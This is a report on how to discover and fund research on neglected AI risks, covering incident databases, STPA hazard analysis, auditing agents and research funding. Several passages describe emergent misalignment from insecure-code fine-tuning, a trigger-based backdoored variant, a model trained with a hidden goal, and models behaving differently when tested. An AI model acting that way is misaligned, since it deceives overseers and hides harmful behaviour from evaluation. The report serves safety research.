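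### Working back from recorded incidents

Another approach is to collect cases where AI has already done harm and look for patterns that nobody predicted. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Volunteers send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's monitor uses language models to pick events out of the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The OECD's total includes duplicates, because the software can treat articles about the same event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart.

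Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in such a database:

1. The harm must be detectable.
2. Someone must recognise that AI caused it.
3. Someone must make a record that survives.
4. The record must reach a person who reports it.
5. The database must pick up the report.
6. The report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would pass all six. In practice the odds vary greatly from case to case. A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes every filter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

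They also estimated, independently of the records, that in 2025 chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with American users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, only six of which described individual cases. The estimate is probably too high, because it uses failure rates from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, the database would have an individual entry for only about one case in 7,000.

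The counts can also be misleading about trends. Matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while the number of people seeking this kind of help from chatbots tripled. On their figures, the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, so chatbots were probably becoming safer per conversation.

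The incidents a database records also depend on what its editors choose to research. Reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). About 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo. The country probably doesn't have a tenth of the world's AI incidents, so similar searches elsewhere would presumably find many more that English-speaking journalists missed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also notes that the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

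Slow harms are the hardest to find through incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone could report. It also notes that the data contain no child's own account, since every case comes through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or platform. The batch that included Kosovo has only five entries on economic harm. One is an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. The database dates the incident to June 2022 but added it about four years later.

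These weaknesses matter less for discovering a kind of harm than for measuring it, because one good report can reveal a harm nobody had recognised. The two entries from 2024 on chatbots and suicide were enough to show that the problem existed. But a news report seldom contains enough information to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. European and Californian law now requires some developers to report serious incidents, but doesn't require regulators to publish the reports.

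Incident reports would probably not have revealed emergent misalignment. If a company's assistant had told a customer that humans deserve to be enslaved, the story might well have reached an incident database, but nobody reading it could have traced the cause to insecure code in the training data. Most readers would have blamed a strange prompt.

### Hazard analysis from engineering

Aircraft designers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, to find dangers before there are any accidents to learn from. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI developers should adopt it. The developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no description of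 a systematic way to identify hazards.

The method has four stages, illustrated here with a software company that fine-tunes a bought-in model on its own code, then uses the same model to answer customers' questions.

The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here one loss is harm to a customer who follows the assistant's advice, and the hazard is that the assistant gives dangerous advice.

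They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. Engineers choose the training data. A reviewer approves or blocks each new version of the assistant, using test results to judge how it behaves.

The third stage takes every control action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe in four situations. For the reviewer's power to block a version, the answers might be:

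| Situation | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't block | A version that gives dangerous advice reaches customers |
| The reviewer blocks, and the block causes the hazard | An older version with a known fault stays in use |
| The reviewer blocks at the wrong time | Customers have already followed the advice |
| The reviewer blocks for the wrong length of time | The assistant returns before engineers have corrected it |

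Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. The reviewer might fail to block a dangerous version because the tests cover only programming. The new training data contained only code, so everyone assumed the assistant's other behaviour had stayed the same. The obvious remedy is to repeat the general safety tests after every round of training, whatever the data contained.

That remedy would have caught emergent misalignment in this company's assistant without anyone predicting it. But the example benefits from hindsight, because analysts in 2024 could have written down the same assumption and decided it was too safe to be worth checking, as the experts in Betley's survey might have. STPA is good at exposing such assumptions, but it doesn't show which are false. It also produces many of them. An organisation with 25 control actions has 100 questions to answer before it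 starts looking for causes.

The best evidence that this kind of analysis is worth the effort comes from outside AI safety. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers spent five months working part-time on a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of one service's reliability. They found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, although people judging past incidents can easily overestimate what they would have noticed beforehand.

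The results also depend on who writes the list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, points out that engineers have usually applied it to technologies where people agree about what is unsafe. People agree that a plane crash is unacceptable, but they disagree about how persuasive a chatbot should be. If the owner of one of the petrol stations carried out an STPA, the losses would probably include bad publicity and falling profits, but they would include high prices for drivers only if someone invited a driver to take part.

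### Open-ended testing

The remaining method is to let people or models explore a system without a fixed list of failures to look for. Hardly any safety benchmarks do this. To do more of it, Yu and colleagues recommend fuzzing, in which software keeps altering a set of starting prompts to produce stranger and more complicated ones. They also suggest setting up websites where outsiders can submit new failures and get credit for them, and involving people from outside the field who might notice harms that researchers miss.

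Fuzzing mostly finds new ways to trigger a failure that the tester already has in mind, because something has to judge whether each reply is bad. A more open approach is to ask an AI agent to find out whether anything is wrong with a model. Anthropic tested this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) on a model it had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It worked out the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a supervising agent ran many investigations and pooled their findings. Another agent, which held many short conversations at once, found seven of ten odd behaviours that the researchers had planted.

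These success rates are useful for a tool that costs little to rerun. But they may not apply to real blind spots, because the researchers could only plant problems they had thought of.

A success rate also doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a developer audits 100 models, five of which have a hidden problem. The audit finds 42% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound models, a figure chosen only for illustration. That gives about two correct alarms and nine or ten false ones. Real tools do raise false alarms, as the agent benchmark ToolEmu did in nearly a third of cases. Developers can check some alarms easily by repeating the conversation, but checking a claim that a model has a secret goal takes far longer because the model may behave well in every conversation they try.

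Open-ended testing is the only one of these methods that could have found emergent misalignment directly. If the fine-tuned model misbehaved on 6% of varied questions, an auditor who asked 50 of them would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. But nobody had a reason to audit that model. It had learned a bad programming habit, so the natural test was whether it wrote bad code. Hazard analysis could have supplied a reason by showing that the company was relying on an untested assumption about the rest of the model's behaviour.

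Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could still have asked thousands of questions without finding the misalignment. Searching the training data might have revealed the trigger, but outside auditors seldom have access to that data.

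## Ways of redirecting research

Once a neglected risk is found, researchers still need a reason to work on it. Most already have a subject, with tools, colleagues and a reputation tied to it, and the companies with the best data on deployed systems have reasons not to share it. Funders can pay people to change subject, experts can publish an agreed list of priorities, and governments can make companies disclose more. AI systems also do a growing share of research, and they can be assigned to new subjects without persuasion.

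### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best evidence about funding calls comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of biomedical research, and it gives many of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues calls that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Agency staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where they have no active grants.

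Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. He paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls, making 20.2 million pairs, and recorded who applied for what. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. He could then compare how much similarity to past work and the money on offer each influenced the decision to apply, after accounting for how many competitors each scientist would expect.

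About one in 1,800 pairings of a scientist with a funding call led to an application, and the call's similarity to the scientist's past work mattered far more than the money on offer. In one version of the model, raising similarity by one standard deviation increased the chance of an application by about 16 in 10,000, while raising the money by one standard deviation increased it by 2 to 4 in 10,000.

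Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early draft put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The move is small. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A similar next project would be a dengue vaccine for monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV. The HIV-related project would need four times the expected funding to be as attractive as the dengue one.

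Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, a change common in his data. The average award in one of his samples was worth about $1.9 million over its lifetime.

He tested whether the money changed scientists' work by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants a lasting change therefore has to keep paying, or build something that other funders will take over.

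The calls may still be worth the money. The early draft concluded that directed and undirected research were about equally good value. The published article is more favourable to directed research, finding that the scientists who win targeted grants are more productive, which may more than make up for the cost of moving them.

### Moving people into a small AI subject

Arb Research estimates that 20 to 25 people work full time on multi-agent safety. Doubling that number by recruiting 20 established researchers from neighbouring subjects would cost $80 million, or $16 million a year over five years, if each needed the $4 million that Myers estimated. That yearly cost is less than 1% of the about $1.85 billion that the thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Most of the money would pay for the research itself. An open competition would have to offer larger grants, though,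 because applicants consider the chance of losing.

The cost of changing topics could be quite different for AI researchers than for biomedical researchers. A biomedical laboratory may own individual machines that cost more than $100,000, while an AI researcher who switches from testing one model to testing several can keep nearly all the same tools. Moving from interpretability to studying how chatbots affect psychiatric patients would probably cost more, since it requires different skills and a hospital's cooperation.

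Newcomers are much cheaper to fund because they have no earlier subject to give up. A MATS summer fellow's stipend and computing allowance come to $27,000, so 20 fellows would cost $540,000 plus the programme's running costs. But fellows mostly work on what their mentors know, so the funder would still have to persuade some established researchers to switch subjects. Four mentors at Myers's price, with five fellows each, would cost about $16.5 million, around a fifth of the first plan. The 20 fellows would still be beginners, and they would need jobs when the summer ended.

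Targeted calls don't attract newcomers by themselves. In Myers's data, new investigators sent in about 20% of the applications to the calls and 26% of those to the open competitions. But about 60% of the proposals to the calls involved human subjects, compared with 38% in the open competitions, partly because of the topics the agency chose. This is encouraging for AI safety, where about 1% of conference papers study people, because it suggests that funders can get more of these studies by asking for them.

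The wording of a call for proposals also matters, since scientists prefer topics close to their current work. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, the NIH asked for a Zika vaccine as part of a broader call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens, so researchers who worked on other viruses could apply with little adjustment. But a broad call also lets applicants describe what they were already doing in the funder's terms. This is especially likely in AI safety because so much ordinary AI progress can pass for safety research.

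The hundreds of applications to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project are good evidence that a broad call can attract people from many fields. Keeping them after the grants end will be harder, because winners of NIH grants drifted back towards their old work at about that point. Research on concentration of power through AI has had much less money. 80,000 Hours found a $4 million round of grants, which on Myers's estimate is about enough to get one established scientist to change direction.

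A funder can also pay for a description of the problem, which costs far less. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, published Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks in February 2025. Two months later the AI Risk Repository added those risks as a category, and by 2026 the Singapore Consensus covered them too. The report wasn't the only cause, since companies were releasing many more agents at the time. But it gave researchers named failures to test for, and several agent benchmarks now cover them.

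Myers knows of no grant whose purpose is simply to let a laboratory change its focus. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* gives some reasons to try one. She interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that changes of direction mid-project were common. Some followed a failure or a lucky accident, and others were required by institutions, which moved malaria researchers onto COVID, for example. Many of those who changed direction had a flexible grant that allowed it. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can reach only a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

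Coburn concludes that funders who want to steer research have to do more than issue calls for proposals, for example by tolerating failure and allowing changes mid-project. Her evidence is weaker than Myers's, because she asked people to explain their own careers and had no comparison group. She suggests an experiment comparing flexible grants with traditional ones. Flexibility could also work against a funder trying to fill a particular gap, since researchers who are free to follow their results may leave the neglected subject.

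### The Singapore Consensus as a shared agenda

Researchers can agree on a list of work that needs doing even when they disagree about what to fund. The Singapore Consensus is an attempt at such a list, and its two editions show how much the contents can change in a year.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It covered societal resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm, in a short subsection of the section on control. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues made resilience a fourth main area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

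Some of the change is rearrangement, since the 2025 subsection already called for stronger economic, biological and information security, institutions that could adapt to autonomous AI systems, and coordinated responses to incidents. But the 2026 edition is more specific. For example, it calls for research into how AI agents could build reputations and make contracts, partly to prevent gradual disempowerment. It also suggests that governments may need to prepare for AI-enabled terrorism within months.

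The new prominence of resilience is in line with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which calls it the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks. The three researchers have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to study resilience and the pace of AI progress.

The Consensus covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It also excludes research on AI policy, an awkward restriction for its section on resilience. Much of society's resilience depends on hospitals, courts and emergency services, and improving them is largely a question of policy. The section deals mostly with things that technical researchers can build, such as tools for tracing AI-made images and standards for identifying AI agents.

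The exclusion of policy also explains why concentrated power gets so little space. Bengio and colleagues mention in their conclusion that better technical tools won't provide checks on power. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Their agreement makes the document more useful, but probably also less likely to name those companies' leaders as a threat.

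An unranked list of priorities is less helpful to a funder. Bengio and colleagues say that the contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research goals, which range from screening orders for synthetic DNA to teaching the public to recognise scams. They also acknowledge that they wrote in English and that participants came from only some parts of the world. Nobody can yet tell whether the new section will attract researchers, since the 2026 edition came out in July and conference papers take months to appear. A simple test would be to repeat Silva and Oduro's count in a few years with a category for resilience.

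### Duties to report and access to data

Governments can turn a consensus's recommendations into requirements. European and Californian rules have already made OpenAI list manipulation as a risk again, though without the thresholds it sets for other risks. Requiring companies to name a risk therefore seems less effective than requiring them to publish evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers for reporting systems that produce evidence researchers can use, and suggest that companies and countries share incident reports, as competing aircraft makers do with accident data.

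Researchers would learn more from such a duty if companies also had to report how much people use their products, because incident counts alone can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company reports 30 conversations in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm and another reports 10. The first company looks worse. But if it handled 300 million conversations and the second handled 20 million, the second company's rate is five times as high, at one in 2 million compared with one in 10 million.

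Companies that search harder for harm will find more of it, so a badly designed reporting duty can punish the careful ones. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company to search a random sample of conversations in the same way. They could also keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals, which would protect users and reduce the risk of lawsuits. But totals rarely explain why something went wrong, so some independent researchers would still need to see the underlying records.

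Access to deployed systems matters most for rare harms. If a new version of a chatbot raised the share of users who develop delusions from 10 to 15 in 100,000, a trial would need about 780,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. No university could recruit that many people. A company with 800 million weekly users could run the trial on 0.2% of them by releasing the new version gradually and comparing the two groups. Bengio and colleagues recommend such trials for effects on mental health, with a cautious and gradual release as in clinical trials.

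The company would then know the answer, but nobody outside would unless the law required disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial model, since it lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. Conversations with chatbots are often more private than posts on social media, so handing them over would be harder to justify. It might be better if outsiders submitted questions and the company ran them on its own logs and returned only totals. Anthropic's Clio shows that this kind of analysis is possible. Someone other than the company would have to choose the questions, though, or the company could decline the ones it didn't want answered.

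Reporting can help only with harm that shows up in use. Even a record of every conversation would provide little evidence about whether a future system will resist correction. A law that lists specific risks can include only those that legislators have heard of.

### Whether automated research will fill the gaps

An AI system can change subjects without re-equipping a laboratory or giving up a reputation, so the costs that Myers measured mostly disappear. If AI can do research cheaply on any question, a subject with 20 researchers could get the equivalent of thousands.

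AI systems are already very good at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. The study measured efficiency by how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have kept improving at roughly the old rate.

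Which risks are neglected depends mostly on which problems researchers choose. Sherburn counts choosing interesting problems as part of good research judgement, but the benchmark doesn't measure this because each problem is fixed in advance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to work on, with six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and further credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The scientists who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

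The agents made mistakes that matter for work on neglected problems. They began with hypotheses close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. Human researchers who drop a hard question for one that will yield a paper behave similarly, though they have careers to protect.

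Kapoor and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. It is good evidence that the gap existed in the summer of 2026, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated measurements. The two tests also used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have overtaken, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, which should settle whether better models close the gap.

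Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to test whether models can recognise a good research idea. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, and experienced researchers had agreed on the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

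A model that judges research ideas as experts do might still not look for gaps. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 90,000 AI-written proposals by how closely they matched what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model thinks like an expert, but even an excellent proposal on a risk that the field ignored would score badly. Training models to do well on such a test would therefore train them to share the field's blind spots.

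AI will probably fill some gaps quickly. A lot of neglected work is easy to check and merely tedious, such as translating a safety test into forty languages, or repeating every general safety test each time a company fine-tunes a model. One interested person could now have agents do it. AI will help much less with work that has stalled because nobody knows what would count as an answer, such as how to define a goal or whether a model can suffer.

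Meanwhile, AI may widen the lead of subjects with good measurements. Suppose ten researchers are split evenly between checkable and open-ended problems, and AI makes the first group ten times as productive and the second 1.5 times. Open-ended work then falls from half of total output to 13%, although nobody has changed subject and both groups produce more. The researchers could respond by leaving most of the checkable work to AI. If one of them stayed on checkable problems and nine worked on open-ended ones, both kinds of output would still be higher than before AI arrived. Whether they move depends on whether funders and reviewers reward slower work when checkable problems yield many more papers.

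It also depends on who owns the models and computers. Companies own the most capable models and most of the computing power, and they will direct automated research much as they direct their employees. Bengio and colleagues recommend developing measures of how far AI has automated research, including whether progress on safety keeps pace with capabilities. Those measures would show whether safety was falling behind, but they would also have to be broken down by subject, because a developer could report rapid safety research overall while its agents all worked on the same few subjects.

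### The argument that incentives matter more than research

All these remedies assume that society needs research it doesn't have. But in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document meant to promote research, Bengio and colleagues suspect that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck to managing AI risks. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In some prominent cases, researchers had predicted the problem and known for years how to reduce it, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act.

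Their own descriptions suggest that this is true of some problems and false of others.

| Problem | Main obstacle, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Mostly adoption of known safeguards, though users can still strip some of them out |
| Marking AI-generated content | Common standards and use of the tools in applications |
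| Models that behave differently when they notice a test | Missing evaluation methods |
| Dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download | Missing safeguards that survive later training |
| Rules and institutions for AI agents | Immature designs, and doubt that institutions will adapt fast enough |

A law with penalties would probably do more good on the top two problems than another research paper. The next two problems would remain even if every company did its best, because nobody yet has a reliable method to adopt.

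Recorded incidents are also a biased sample of risks. They tend to be familiar kinds of failure, which researchers are more likely to know how to fix, so a list of them will make existing methods look more complete than they are.

Companies have commercial reasons to solve some problems. Bengio and colleagues report that worries about safety and reliability are a leading obstacle to selling AI agents, so developers should want to make agents that don't delete customers' files. The incentive is weaker when the victims aren't customers, like the drivers at the petrol stations, or aren't profitable customers, like patients who need a translation from Tigrinya. Research on those harms is also less likely to lead to change unless a regulator or court uses it.

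Better incentives often depend on research, however. OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold because its staff couldn't get the evidence to apply it, and a regulator enforcing such a threshold would have the same difficulty. A government could already fine companies for leaving out known filters against abusive images, but before it could fine them for releasing models that behave well only during tests, it would need a way to detect such models.
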